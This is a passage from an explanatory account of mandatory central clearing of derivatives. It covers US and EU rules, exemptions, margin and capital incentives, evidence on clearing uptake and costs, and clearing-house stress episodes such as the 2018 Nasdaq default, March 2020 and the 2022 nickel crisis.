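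The CFTC's *Clearing Requirement Determination Under Section 2(h) of the CEA* (2012) was the first to apply this test. Its treatment of credit indices, which are credit default swaps on a basket of companies, illustrates how the factors worked. Index providers issue a new series at intervals, and the latest series made up nearly 60 per cent of trading. The CFTC still included many older series in the requirement. Firms held large positions in them, and the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform had warned that traders would otherwise move to them to avoid clearing. The clearing houses set prices from their members' daily quotes and could force a member to trade at the price it had quoted, so a member could lose money on a careless or dishonest quote.

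On insolvency, the CFTC cited American bankruptcy law, under which no court can stop a clearing house from closing out a failed member's positions, and legal opinions obtained by the London-based ICE Clear Europe. On the third factor, ISDA, the derivatives industry's trade association, complained that the CFTC had not considered how the mandate would concentrate risk in the clearing houses themselves. The CFTC replied that it had dealt with this when it examined how clearing houses manage their risks. That answers only part of the objection, because a clearing house can manage its risks well and still become so large that its failure would be worse than the failures it was meant to contain.

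None of the 33 comment letters opposed the proposal outright, and the commissioners approved it by five votes to none. It helped that clearing houses already cleared every class on the list. The CFTC said openly that it had started with these swaps because their markets were large and a working method for clearing them existed. The CFTC (2012) announced six classes on 28 November:

| Class | What the parties exchange | Scope |
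|---|---|---|
| Fixed-to-floating swaps | A fixed rate for a market rate | Dollar, euro and sterling, 28 days to 50 years; yen, to 30 years |
| Basis swaps | One market rate for another | As above |
| Forward rate agreements | A rate agreed now for one future period | The same four currencies, 3 days to 3 years |
| Overnight index swaps | A fixed rate for a rate based on overnight lending | Dollar, euro and sterling, 7 days to 2 years |
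| North American credit indices | A premium for protection against defaults | Selected CDX series, 3 to 10 years |
| European credit indices | A premium for protection against defaults | Selected iTraxx series, 5 or 10 years |

A trader could check a swap against this list in a minute. The list also excluded many swaps, including rate swaps with built-in options and those on credit indices cut into tranches that take losses in a set order. AIG's multisector swaps would not have fit any of the six classes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulated swaps on a single company's debt, and by the end of 2016 it had not required them to be cleared.

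The duty to clear applied only to new swaps and took effect in three steps during 2013. Swap dealers and the most active private funds had to start on 11 March, other financial firms on 10 June, and pension plans and accounts run by outside managers on 9 September. When the CFTC (2013) announced the start, the duty covered only five of the six classes. The sixth, European credit indices, was delayed until a clearing house offered to clear them for clients as well as dealers, because the CFTC would not compel firms to use a service closed to them.

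A list this exact encourages firms to design swaps that fall outside it. The CFTC therefore made it unlawful to evade the duty knowingly or recklessly, and said that a firm would lack a legitimate business purpose if it chose an uncleared swap mainly to avoid the costs of clearing. It declined to draw a bright line, saying that one could serve as "a roadmap for engaging in evasive or abusive conduct". This left firms with less certainty. A firm that really needs an unusual hedge may have to show that cost was not the main reason for choosing it.

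### Why Europe started in 2016

The EU adopted the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) in July 2012. Under EMIR, the process of making clearing mandatory can start in two ways. In the "bottom-up" procedure, a national regulator authorises a clearing house to clear a class of derivatives, and the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, must then consider whether to make clearing that class mandatory. In the "top-down" procedure, ESMA identifies a class that should be cleared but that no clearing house yet clears.

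The first clearing obligation came through the bottom-up procedure. ESMA's *Draft technical standards on the Clearing Obligation* (2014) used seven characteristics, including currency, maturity and reference rate, to define the classes of contract that had to be cleared. Several firms pointed out that real swaps have many more features, so a contract could match the definition and still be too unusual for any clearing house to accept. Read literally, the rule would have banned such a contract. ESMA answered that the obligation was meant to cover only contracts that clearing houses accept, and should not become a trading ban.

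Much of the delay arose because national regulators had to re-examine clearing houses under EMIR's new standards, including those that had cleared swaps for years, before ESMA could propose a clearing duty. The timeline in The OTC Space's *ESMA Mandatory Clearing* shows that the detailed rules took effect on 15 March 2013 and that existing clearing houses applied for authorisation by that September. Nasdaq OMX in Sweden was authorised first, on 18 March 2014, and LCH's London clearing house, which runs SwapClear, followed in June. By then, American firms had been required to clear swaps for more than a year.

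ESMA sent its draft to the Commission on 1 October 2014, and in December the Commission asked for changes. One change concerned trades between a European company and a foreign member of the same group. EMIR exempted these only where the Commission had formally found the foreign country's rules equivalent, and it had not yet done so for any country. The Commission proposed to treat every country as equivalent for up to three years. ESMA's *Draft RTS on the Clearing Obligation on Interest Rate Swaps* (2015) supported the aim but objected that a technical standard could not rewrite an essential part of the law. It also noted that the Commission's amendments added six weeks to the process and lengthened the period for objections by Parliament and the Council from one month to three, with a possible three more. The final text postponed the clearing duty for such trades, the kind of solution ESMA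 had offered to explore.

The Commission also limited "frontloading", a rule in EMIR that could require firms to clear contracts they had signed before the clearing duty began. A bank cannot price a swap properly without knowing whether it will later have to post margin to a clearing house, so the Commission postponed frontloading until firms could tell which contracts it would cover. It exempted smaller financial firms entirely.

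*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/2205* (2015) finally set the EU's dates for clearing four types of interest rate derivative, the same ones the CFTC had chosen in 2012. Clearing members had to start on 21 June 2016, since they already had connections to clearing houses. Other financial firms and funds whose groups held more than €8 billion of uncleared derivatives followed on 21 December. Smaller ones had until June 2017, which the EU later extended by two years. Non-financial companies had until December 2018.

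It was prudent for Europe to inspect clearing houses before mandating clearing, because a mandate forces firms to depend on them. The United States could move faster partly because the CFTC already registered and examined US clearing houses.

Japan had started before either, on a small scale. From 1 November 2012, certain financial institutions had to clear credit default swaps on a Japanese index and yen interest rate swaps based on LIBOR, then the main benchmark for lending between banks. According to the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune, only one clearing house, the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation (JSCC), was licensed to clear these trades, so all of them had to go through it. Because Japan covered few products and used a single domestic clearing house, it avoided most of the questions that took Europe four years to settle.

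### Who did not have to clear

American and European lawmakers exempted several kinds of user or contract, for rather different reasons.

Commercial companies got the broadest exemption. An airline or manufacturer that uses a swap to hedge usually gains on its business when it loses on the swap, so the FSB thought its failure less likely to cause large losses elsewhere. Such a company may also struggle to find cash for daily margin calls, even when the hedge is working. In the United States, a non-financial firm hedging commercial risk can choose not to clear, and the CFTC extended the exception to banks with less than $10 billion in assets. Under EMIR, a non-financial company had to clear only if its derivatives, excluding hedges, exceeded a threshold, initially €1 billion of notional amount for credit or equity derivatives and €3 billion for other types. The FSB wanted regulators to monitor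 exempt companies through trade reporting and to withdraw an exemption if their positions grew dangerous.

The US Treasury exempted foreign exchange swaps and forwards in November 2012. The parties to these contracts exchange full amounts of two currencies on fixed dates, once in a forward and twice in a swap. Most contracts last only days or weeks, and the main danger is that one side pays and the other does not. Large banks already had a settlement system that releases the two payments together. A clearing house that guaranteed the payments would have to be able to find the full amount in the right currency at short notice, a much larger commitment than covering changes in the value of other swaps. The objection to the exemption is that longer contracts can build up counterparty risk as other derivatives do. Foreign exchange contracts of all kinds, including some that the Treasury did not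 exempt, made up about a tenth of OTC notional amounts at the end of 2011.

Trades between companies in the same group could also stay uncleared. Banks often move risk from a local subsidiary to a central desk that hedges it, and the European Commission did not want clearing to hinder this. It required the group to evaluate and control the risk centrally. The exemption makes sense as long as the group's companies survive or fail together, but it is less reassuring to the creditors of one subsidiary if another fails.

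The EU exempted pension funds from clearing because of the cost. These funds use long interest rate swaps to match the pensions they owe, and they keep most of their money in bonds and shares. To have cash ready for variation margin, they would have to keep some of that money in assets that earned less, and pensioners would bear the loss. The exemption was supposed to be temporary, but the EU kept extending it until June 2023. American pension plans got no exemption, only the later start in September 2013. Although European funds, especially Dutch ones, relied more heavily on long swaps, clearing was evidently possible for a pension fund, and the dispute was over who should pay for it.

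### The price of staying outside

The Pittsburgh pledge had also called for higher capital requirements on contracts outside clearing. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, gave most trading exposures to an approved clearing house a risk weight of 2 per cent. The weight for an exposure to another bank is commonly 20 per cent or more. With a basic capital ratio of 8 per cent, an exposure of $10 million then needs

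$10m × 2% × 8% = $16,000

of capital if it is to a clearing house, and

$10m × 20% × 8% = $160,000

if it is to the bank. Banks also have to hold capital against falls in the creditworthiness of their uncleared counterparties. But the FSB had warned in 2010 that the cost of initial margin could outweigh such savings, and capital rules do not bind a hedge fund or a manufacturer.

Margin rules for uncleared contracts had a wider reach. The Basel Committee and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, agreed on them in September 2013. Both sides must exchange variation margin, and large users must also post initial margin calculated with 99 per cent confidence over ten days. The minimum assumption for cleared swaps is five days. A longer period makes sense where no clearing house stands ready to run an auction, and it also makes clearing more attractive. For the five-year, $100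 million swap from the previous section, the simple formula gives

2.326 × 6 × √10 × $46,000 ≈ $2.03 million,

or 41 per cent more than the $1.44 million for five days.

The incentive to clear is weaker than these figures suggest. On LCH's stricter settings, the same swap required about $1.70 million in margin from a member and $2.0 million from a client, and the client would have posted practically the same amount without clearing. Clearing can still save a large trader a lot through netting. But the rules for uncleared trades let two groups leave up to €50 million of initial margin unposted between them, so a smaller user may post none.

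Regulators brought in the initial margin requirement by size of group, measured by the average notional amount of uncleared derivatives:

| Start | Groups with more than |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | €3 trillion |
| September 2017 | €2.25 trillion |
| September 2018 | €1.5 trillion |
| September 2019 | €0.75 trillion |
| September 2021 | €50 billion |
| September 2022 | €8 billion |

The EU missed the first date and began in February 2017. Regulators delayed the last two steps, first because they saw how many smaller firms those steps would cover, and then because of the pandemic. The rules did not apply to all the intended firms until 2022, ten years after the G20's deadline.

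### The missed deadline and the quarrel over recognition

The G20 had promised to finish by the end of 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Comparing G-20 Reform of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets*, from February 2013, found that only the United States appeared to have met all the commitments in time. This was generous, because it counted laws and rules, and no American firm had to clear a swap until March 2013. A June 2015 article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine was stricter. The OTC Space's *Stymied OTC Derivative Market Reform*, which introduced the article, reported that no jurisdiction had fully carried out any of the reforms and that some had not begun. Several countries were waiting for the United States and Europe to make their rules compatible.

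One swap can fall under two countries' laws. If each country requires its firms to use a clearing house it has approved, and no clearing house has both approvals, a trade between their firms is illegal whichever clearing house they choose. *Japan Weighs In on Dodd-Frank* (Flanagan, 2013) reported that Japanese firms feared being unable to trade some yen swaps at all, because the United States had not authorised Japan's clearing house, JSCC. The CFTC had given JSCC temporary relief, on condition that it cleared nothing for American customers.

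The dispute between Washington and Brussels lasted longer. Under EMIR, a European firm could meet its clearing duty through a foreign clearing house only if ESMA had recognised that clearing house, and ESMA could do so only after the Commission had judged the foreign country's rules equivalent to the EU's. European banks would also have faced much higher capital charges on business cleared through an unrecognised clearing house. The Commission adopted its first equivalence decisions on 30 October 2014, for Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore, but not for the United States.

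The two sides disagreed mainly about margin on exchange-traded futures. European margin rules were based on a clearing house needing two days to close out a failed member's futures, and American rules on it needing one. The Americans argued that their shorter period did not mean less protection, because their clearing houses collected margin on each client's position separately, while European ones could offset clients' positions against one another. Both sides had a point, and neither wanted to make its own clearing houses change. The European Commission also objected that European clearing houses with American customers had to register with the CFTC and follow two sets of rules.

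The European Commission and the CFTC settled in February 2016. The Commission agreed to treat American rules as equivalent for clearing houses that met certain conditions, including a two-day period for members' own futures positions, and the CFTC agreed to accept compliance with many European rules in place of its own. ESMA recognised the Chicago exchange group CME that June, days before the first European clearing duty took effect. OTC swaps had hardly been in dispute, since both sides already used five days for them, but the quarrel over futures had put at risk the banks' access to the clearing houses they had to use under the swap mandate.

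### The law since 2016

Later changes have mostly adjusted the original duties. The CFTC's *Clearing Requirement Determination Under Section 2(h) of the Commodity Exchange Act* (2016) extended the American duty to interest rate swaps in more currencies from December 2016. When LIBOR ended after a manipulation scandal, regulators had to rewrite their lists of contracts because many of the listed swaps referred to that rate. The CFTC revised its list in August 2022, according to its *Clearing Requirement* page. The EU exempted its smallest financial firms in 2019, after finding that some had trouble getting any bank to clear for them.

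The latest European reform, EMIR 3, took effect in December 2024 and is largely about where firms clear. After Britain left the EU, most euro interest rate swaps still went through LCH in London, outside the EU's direct control. Since June 2025, firms with large positions in certain contracts, including euro interest rate swaps, have had to keep an active account at a clearing house inside the EU. The most active of these firms must regularly clear a small number of representative trades there. The Commission originally wanted the power to set a minimum share of business for these accounts, but banks objected that splitting their positions would reduce netting and raise their costs, and legislators adopted the weaker requirement. In January 2025 the Commission also extended its acceptance of British clearing houses to June 2028, so European firms can keep using London for most of their trades.

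In December 2023, the SEC took mandatory clearing beyond derivatives by deciding to require it for many trades in US government bonds and for loans secured by them. In February 2025 it postponed both deadlines by a year, to the end of 2026 for purchases and sales and to June 2027 for the loans.

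## How much clearing the mandate produced, and at what cost

In 2009 roughly 24 per cent of outstanding interest rate derivatives and 5 per cent of outstanding credit derivatives were centrally cleared. By early 2018 the shares had reached about 60 and 38 per cent, according to the FSB's *Incentives to centrally clear over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives* (2018), the main international evaluation of the reforms. ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), which draws on BIS data, puts them at at least 64.9 and 54.0 per cent at the end of 2025. Most of the growth in the interest rate share therefore came before 2018, while the credit share has kept rising.

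### What the percentages count

The raw totals look more impressive. They put 78.8 per cent of interest rate derivatives and 70.2 per cent of credit default swaps in clearing houses at the end of 2025. But novation turns one contract into two, which inflates the cleared side. Suppose dealers have agreed only two swaps, each for $100 million, and cleared one of them. The uncleared swap adds $100 million to the total. The cleared swap has become two contracts with the clearing house and adds $200 million, so clearing houses appear to hold two thirds of the market when dealers cleared only half of it. If c is the raw share, the correction is

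cleared share = (c/2) / (1 − c/2).

With c at 78.8 per cent, this gives about 65 per cent. This is a minimum, because halving overcorrects when only one of the two new contracts belongs to a dealer that reports to the BIS.

The starting point is less certain than the end point because BIS had no direct figures on cleared interest rate derivatives before June 2016. The evaluation worked backwards from that date using the growth of SwapClear. The FSB's own rough estimate in 2010 was 31 per cent. Notional totals also understate clearing, because dealers regularly cancel cleared swaps that offset one another. This practice, called compression, shrinks the cleared total without changing anyone's risk.

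In American data from May 2018, clearing was much less common outside the products that the CFTC had made subject to clearing. Clearing houses held 69 per cent of fixed-to-floating swaps, 82 per cent of overnight index swaps and 87 per cent of forward rate agreements, all of which were subject to the mandate. They held 26 per cent of other interest rate derivatives, and about $0.5 billion of the $765 billion in options on credit default swaps and other unusual credit products.

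Most foreign exchange contracts also stayed outside clearing. BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025) counted $155 trillion of these contracts, including $100 trillion of forwards and swaps maturing within a year. The US Treasury had exempted such forwards and swaps from the mandate, and two thirds of the large dealers surveyed in 2018 did not offer clients clearing for OTC foreign exchange. Across all types of derivative, uncleared contracts between a large dealer and another kind of firm made up 26.2 per cent of notional amounts in June 2024, which the trade publication Risk.net reported as a record in *Record share of OTC trades eschews interdealer, CCP channels*.

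### How much of the rise came from the mandate

Dealers had cleared swaps voluntarily for a decade before the 2009 Pittsburgh summit, so some of the growth would have happened anyway. German data on new swaps tied to Euribor, the main euro lending benchmark, help to separate the mandate's effect from that trend. By mid-2015, a year before the EU's mandate took effect, German dealers were already clearing 90 per cent of their trades with other dealers but only 20 per cent of their trades with clients. The client share rose to more than 70 per cent by mid-2017 as the mandate reached clients. Some dealers may have cleared early because American rules required it or because they expected European rules to. Even so, the mandate seems to have changed clients' behaviour much more than dealers'.

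The margin rules for uncleared contracts also encouraged clearing of products that no one had to clear. Clearing of inflation swaps and non-deliverable forwards (currency contracts settled by a single cash payment) grew fastest from about September 2016, when those rules first applied to the largest firms. Of 39 dealers who answered the evaluation's survey, 34 said that the lower capital charge on cleared trades had also encouraged them to clear.

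Yet clearing houses, dealers, clearing banks and clients in the survey all ranked the mandate first among the drivers of growth in clearing since 2012. If the mandate were removed and every other reform stayed, about a quarter of dealers and a quarter of clients expected to clear less, while 28 per cent of dealers and 16 per cent of clients expected to clear more. The most common answer among dealers was that they would trade wherever it was easiest to find a counterparty. For standard interest rate swaps, all 19 dealers who answered said that this was the cleared market.

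That answer makes the mandate's effect hard to isolate. Traders want to join the pool that other traders use, and a legal duty can move them all at once. One large asset manager told the FSB that it would probably clear less without the mandate, but that being forced into a common pool had given it more firms to trade with, which far outweighed the costs. Once the pool exists, few active firms have a reason to leave, so repealing the mandate could have little visible effect even if it was essential at the start. Nobody has credibly estimated the mandate's share of the increase in clearing.

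### Which firms had a reason to clear

The FSB and the other international standard-setters gave the 2018 evaluation to a group called the Derivatives Assessment Team. It received 118 answers to its general surveys: 17 from clearing houses, 39 from dealers, 18 from banks that clear for clients and 44 from clients. It also asked the 21 largest dealers to price the same hypothetical trades with and without clearing, and 20 did so, in January 2018. The team then compared the average total cost to a client, including the dealer's spread, the cost of funding margin and clearing fees:

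cleared cost advantage = (uncleared cost − cleared cost) / cleared cost.

A result of 30 per cent means that the uncleared trade cost 30 per cent more. The answer for dollar interest rate swaps depended heavily on what collateral the two sides would exchange if they did not clear:

| Collateral on the uncleared swap | Ten-year swap | Thirty-year swap |
|---|---|---|
| Initial and variation margin, in cash | 30% | 49% |
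| Variation margin only, daily | −35% | −27% |
| Variation margin only, weekly | −19% | 1% |
| Variation margin from the dealer only | 32% | 90% |
| None | 40% | 92% |

Firms large enough to owe initial margin whether or not they cleared saved money by clearing. Firms that posted no collateral on uncleared trades also saved, because dealers charged them heavily for the risk of default. The firms with the least reason to clear, many of them smaller financial companies, exchanged variation margin every day but fell below the threshold for initial margin on uncleared trades. Daily payments kept dealers' risk low, so dealers offered these firms good prices, and by not clearing the firms avoided both initial margin and clearing fees.

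These figures all assume a client that clears 50 trades a month. For a client that clears one a month, the 30 per cent advantage on the ten-year swap shrinks to 2 per cent, because clearing banks usually charge a minimum annual fee, which this client spreads over 12 trades a year instead of 600. The calculation also leaves out the expense of setting up access to clearing, which clients ranked among the fixed costs that discouraged them most.

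A CFTC comparison using real client portfolios found that the standard uncleared margin averaged 1.16 times what a clearing house would charge, including add-ons for large or illiquid positions. The simple square-root formula gives a ratio of about 1.4. For at least a quarter of the portfolios, margin was lower without clearing.

The survey calls for caution because the dealers were quoting for hypothetical trades and knew that regulators would read their answers, and because firms with a grievance were more likely to reply. The investment firm Citadel objected that it was premature to draw conclusions about any client's incentives while the margin rules were still being phased in. Citadel was right that more firms would soon owe initial margin, which would move their comparison towards the first row of the table. But the final threshold of €8 billion still left out the smallest users, who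 had been the ones reluctant to clear.

### Evidence from actual trades

*OTC premia* (Cenedese, Ranaldo and Vasios, 2020) avoids the problem of hypothetical quotes by using records of real interest rate swaps that identify both parties to each trade. Clients that wanted protection against rising rates paid dealers a higher fixed rate if the swap was uncleared. The gap was smaller for clients that posted initial margin or had better credit standing, which is consistent with dealers passing on the cost of capital and credit risk. But the paper found no such premium when the buyer was itself a dealer, which suggests that bargaining power matters as well as cost. On the five-year, $100 million swap used earlier, each extra basis point would cost the client about $46,000 over the life of the contract.

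The evidence on credit default swaps is less settled. *The impact of central clearing on counterparty risk, liquidity, and trading* (Loon and Zhong, 2014) studies contracts on single companies that dealers had begun to clear voluntarily. The spread, which is the yearly price of protection, rose around the date when clearing started. This suggests that clearing made protection more reliable, because buyers should pay more when they can rely on the seller. The spread also became less sensitive to the dealer's own credit risk. In a comparison with similar uncleared contracts, clearing was associated with better liquidity and more trading.

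The effect of clearing is hard to isolate because clearing houses do not choose contracts at random. *Liquidity and Central Clearing*, a Bank of Canada paper, found that they picked the most liquid ones, so a cleared contract may trade more easily for reasons unrelated to clearing. *The Impact of Central Clearing on the Market for Single-Name Credit Default Swaps* (2018) tried to correct for this by pairing similar companies and comparing how their contracts changed once one of the pair became cleared. Spreads rose again, but liquidity and trading did not improve. Du, Gadgil and colleagues (2015), using confidential transaction records, found lower spreads on cleared trades. Clearing seems to affect the price of protection, but the evidence that it makes these contracts easier to trade is weak.

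The most detailed recent study, *Clearing Markets and Client Clearing Services* (Gadgil, Lumsdaine and Paddrik, 2026), examined clients using confidential records of credit default swaps, both index contracts that had to be cleared and single-company contracts that did not. After controlling for the type of client and contract, it found that clients got better prices on cleared trades. Clients that took up clearing also began trading with more dealers and relied less on any one of them, although no new dealers entered the market.

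When the margin rules made uncleared trades more expensive, many clients stopped trading single-company contracts rather than pay the fixed costs of clearing. Those that stayed and cleared voluntarily tended to be the most active, or to hold index contracts that already required a clearing arrangement. A smaller user that stops buying protection no longer exposes a dealer to its default, but it also loses a hedge.

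### Finding a clearing member

Every firm covered by a clearing mandate needs access to a clearing house, but most depend on a member bank for it, and the bank can refuse them. Of the 44 clients in the 2018 survey, 68 per cent had struggled to open an account, been turned away by a bank they already used, or had a similar difficulty. Of the 18 clearing banks, 17 said they limited clients' activity in some way. Minimum fees and caps on initial margin were among the limits clients met most often.

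The banks' reasons were mostly financial. A client that trades rarely may not bring in enough fees to cover legal checks, technology and staff. A client whose trades are all in the same direction, like a pension fund hedging its liabilities, needs a lot of margin and uses more of the bank's balance sheet. Banks ranked capital rules as their main reason for dropping clients. One of these rules, the leverage ratio, limits a bank's total exposures relative to its capital, and it did not count the margin clients had posted as reducing those exposures. The ratio was meant to make banks safer, but it discouraged them from offering a service that the clearing mandate had made compulsory. The Basel Committee had begun consulting on a change to the ratio by October 2018.

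A few firms ended up with most of the client clearing business. Five bank-owned firms held more than 80 per cent of client margin for cleared interest rate swaps in the United States, Britain and Japan. The number of firms licensed to clear for clients in the United States, including for futures, fell from 84 in 2008 to 55 in 2018, partly through mergers. But one large European clearing house gained six clearing banks between 2015 and 2017. Margin was also concentrated among clients, with the top 50 of more than 1,800 posting more than half of all client margin at two large clearing houses.

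This leaves smaller clients exposed if their bank withdraws. They expected to need 6.7 months on average to arrange a replacement, while banks typically gave less than three months' notice. 41 per cent of them expected to lose access at least temporarily, or to have their positions closed out, if their clearing bank defaulted.

Gadgil and colleagues found that the client margin handled by the Swiss bank Credit Suisse fell sharply after its client Archegos, an investment firm, collapsed in 2021. Some clients moved to other banks, but those that had relied on Credit Suisse also cut their cleared positions compared with similar clients that had not. The effect was weaker for clients with several clearing banks, but clients most commonly have only one. Client access to clearing now matters more because clients accounted for 73 per cent of the margin at the largest American and European clearing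 houses by January 2025.

### Collateral, fees and the crises that did not happen

Clearing houses required $423.5 billion of initial margin for interest rate derivatives and credit default swaps at the end of 2025, according to ISDA. Firms that post margin get it back if they meet their obligations, so the cost is what they could have earned by using the money elsewhere. If that were half a percentage point a year, the annual cost would be about $2.1 billion. The mandate is not responsible for all of this cost, since many dealers would clear anyway and others would have to post margin on uncleared trades. The leading firms in the uncleared market had collected $524.7 billion of initial margin, on a wider range of contracts.

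Fees are harder to total because banks keep them confidential. In 2018, 21 of the 44 clients said their overall cost of trading cleared derivatives had risen since 2012, and none said it had fallen. Clearing may also have made prices less informative. *Do Credit Default Swaps Still Lead?* (2024) found that credit default swap prices gave less early warning of downgrades after the post-crisis rules took effect, because traders had less reason to research individual companies. It did not separate the effect of clearing from that of the other rules.

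The benefit the G20 wanted in return for these costs was a lower chance of another crisis. Earlier official studies had estimated large net gains from the reforms, but they had to assume how much safer the system would become. The FSB instead cited changes it could observe, such as more collateral, better-funded clearing houses and more clearing, and did not try to combine costs and benefits in one calculation. Most survey respondents also believed that the financial system had become stronger. These precautions and opinions are reasonable signs of progress, but the losses prevented remain unknown.

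More data would not settle whether the mandate is worth its cost, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the mandate costs $5 billion a year and a financial crisis costs $5 trillion. The mandate then pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 0.1 percentage points, or one fewer crisis in a thousand years. The about seventeen years since the 2009 Pittsburgh summit are too short a period to detect a difference that small.

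## Clearing houses under stress, 2018 to 2026

Clearing houses have had several very bad weeks since 2018. Those weeks bear on an objection a few American academics raised when the rules were new, that clearing gathers risk into one firm that no government can allow to fail. The academics also argued that clearing protects a clearing house's members largely at the expense of a failed member's other creditors.

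### Whose losses clearing reduces

Pirrong's *A Bill of Goods* illustrates the point about other creditors with a numerical example in which a dealer, B, fails. B owes C $1 billion on one set of derivatives, and A owes B $500 million on another. B also has $1 billion of other assets and owes $750 million to lenders who have nothing to do with derivatives.

Without clearing, the $500 million from A goes into B's bankruptcy estate, which then has $1.5 billion to meet debts of $1.75 billion. Every creditor gets about 86 cents on the dollar. With clearing, the clearing house passes A's $500 million straight to C and claims only the other $500 million from the estate. The estate now has $1 billion to meet debts of $1.25 billion, so it pays 80 cents on the dollar. The last row of the table extends Pirrong's example to a case where B had also posted $500 million of its assets as initial margin.

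| Arrangement | Paid on C's derivatives | Paid to B's lenders |
|---|---|---|
| No clearing | $857m | $643m |
| Clearing, with netting only | $900m | $600m |
| Clearing, with netting and $500m of margin | $1,000m | $500m |

Each row adds up to $1.5 billion. Netting and margin move money from the lenders to the derivatives side, and they create none.

The transfer would be harmless if the lenders could bear the loss more easily, but Roe (2013) argues in *Clearinghouse Overconfidence* that they often include money market funds, whose investors can all demand their cash at once. One such fund, Reserve Primary, failed in 2008 because it held Lehman's debt. Roe adds that in the 2008 crisis many large institutions lost money together on the same kind of mortgage securities, rather than the crisis spreading from one bankrupt firm. A default fund is little help when many institutions take losses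 at the same time.

Yadav (2013), in *The Problematic Case of Clearinghouses in Complex Markets*, argues that members who share losses take more risk and spend less on checking one another, since each bears only part of the loss from a bad trade. Yadav also argues that a clearing house is badly placed to do the checking when it clears credit derivatives, because it takes on the economic risk of a loan without the lender's legal rights to monitor the borrower or enforce the terms.

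Defenders of the mandate replied that a clearing house would have made AIG post margin long before September 2008, and that regulators could have read its positions in one set of books. Marginal Revolution's *Are clearing mandates inefficient?* (2010), a reply to an earlier paper by Pirrong, added that a government can more easily force a clearing house to hold a lot of capital. In a 2013 response to Yadav, Levitin called the case for clearing houses "tenuous" but still gave them a qualified defense, valuing them mainly as a "fortress of capital". Squire points out in *Clearinghouses as Liquidity Partitioning* (2014) that this capital comes from the members, who would otherwise hold it themselves.

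Squire accepts Pirrong's arithmetic but defends clearing because it pays some creditors sooner, though the total paid to creditors may be the same. A bankruptcy court has to value every asset and settle every claim before it can share out the money, which may take years. A clearing house pays its members at once, and outside lenders wait no longer than they would without it. Earlier payment helps in a panic, when solvent firms fail because they run out of cash. Lehman's cleared and uncleared swaps fit this account well.

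Pirrong's best counter-argument is that clearing also requires cash from everyone at once, when markets are under the most stress. On 19 October 1987, when American share prices crashed, CME made $2 billion of margin calls during the day, compared with about $120 million on a normal day. One firm missed a 7 a.m. deadline to pay $207 million because its bank refused an overdraft, and it paid only after CME's executives appealed to the bank's chairman. CME was late with some of its own payments, and rumours that it would fail pushed prices down further. The Federal Reserve then promised liquidity and encouraged banks to lend.

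The critics' fear about how much collateral the new rules would require has proved exaggerated so far. Roe cited estimates of between $2 trillion and $10 trillion in additional collateral. ISDA counted about $0.95 trillion of initial margin at the end of 2025, on cleared rate and credit derivatives and in the uncleared market combined. ISDA's figures do not cover every market or firm, but the upper estimate still appears to have been far too high.

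### Nasdaq Clearing: one trader and €107 million

Einar Aas traded electricity for his own account in Norway and was himself a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm. In 2018 he bet heavily that the gap between Nordic and German power prices would narrow. On 10 September the gap widened by about 17 times its normal daily change. Aas could not meet the margin call, and Nasdaq declared him in default the next day.

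Nasdaq auctioned the portfolio to a small group of invited members, and the loss exceeded Aas's margin by €114 million. Nasdaq paid the first €7 million from its own capital. The other €107 million came from the default fund for commodities and used up nearly two thirds of the €166 million it held. The members then had to refill the fund within days. Nasdaq later paid them about $23 million in partial compensation. In 2021 the Swedish financial regulator fined the clearing house 300 million kronor over its risk management.

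The default fund worked, since every surviving trader kept its contracts and no other member failed. But the case also supports Yadav's argument. The members who paid had little reason to ask how large Aas's position was, because their contracts were with Nasdaq. Nasdaq had misjudged how much it would cost to sell a position that large to so few buyers, and its owners bore only 6 per cent of the loss beyond his margin. The default was also an easy test by Roe's standard, because the price move ruined one trader in one regional market when the banks and utilities that shared the loss were not short of money.

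### March 2020 and the arithmetic of margin calls

The pandemic was a harder test because it hit almost every market at once. Clearing houses called about $140 billion of variation margin on 9 March 2020, up from a daily average of about $25 billion in February. Initial margin on cleared contracts rose by roughly $300 billion in March, according to a later review by the Basel Committee and the international bodies for payment systems and securities regulators. No large clearing member defaulted. Ronin Capital, a small Chicago trading firm, could not meet its obligations to CME, which auctioned the firm's positions without drawing on the default fund.

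Variation margin and initial margin strain the market differently. Losers pay variation margin to winners, who could in principle lend it back. Pirrong had criticised a BIS study for treating variation margin as unimportant on those grounds. But firms that receive cash in a panic tend to keep it, and the losers still have to find the money within hours. Clearing houses hold on to initial margin and require more of it when volatility rises.

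The five-year, $100 million swap from earlier sections shows how fast the demands can grow. Many margin models update their estimate of volatility every day with a formula such as

σ²(new) = λσ²(old) + (1 − λ)r²

where r is the latest daily change in the swap rate and λ, often about 0.97, is the weight on the past. Start with σ at 6 basis points and initial margin at $1.44 million, and let the rate move by 30 basis points in a day:

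σ²(new) = 0.97 × 36 + 0.03 × 900 ≈ 61.9, so σ(new) ≈ 7.9.

Initial margin rises in proportion to σ, by 31 per cent to about $1.89 million. The bank on the losing side must pay $1.38 million of variation margin and post another $0.45 million of initial margin. That is $1.83 million in a day, more than all the collateral it had posted before. The bank on the winning side must also post the extra $0.45 million.

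A firm without enough cash has to borrow or sell assets. If many firms sell, prices move further, which raises both r and the next day's margin. The sales can also spread to other markets, because a firm short of cash sells whatever it can. In March 2020 firms sold even US government bonds, normally the safest asset to hold in a panic, and the Federal Reserve bought about $1 trillion of them in roughly four weeks. Margin calls were only one cause of the selling. Investors were also withdrawing money from funds, and hedge funds were unwinding trades they had financed with borrowed money. Clearing houses got through the month, but the Federal Reserve was supporting the markets, so their survival is weak evidence that they could have managed without that support.

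### Nickel: a clearing house saved by cancelling trades

Nickel cost about $29,000 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange (LME) on Friday 4 March 2022, shortly after Russia, a major producer, invaded Ukraine. The price rose to about $48,000 by Monday evening and passed $100,000 early on Tuesday. The Chinese metals group Tsingshan had made a very large bet on lower prices. It held much of this position through private contracts with banks, so the exchange could not see all of it.

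The exchange's clearing house, LME Clear, calculated that Tuesday's prices would require margin calls of $19.75 billion, which would probably have caused several members to default. The LME suspended nickel trading at 08:15. It then cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion, and trading did not resume for more than a week.

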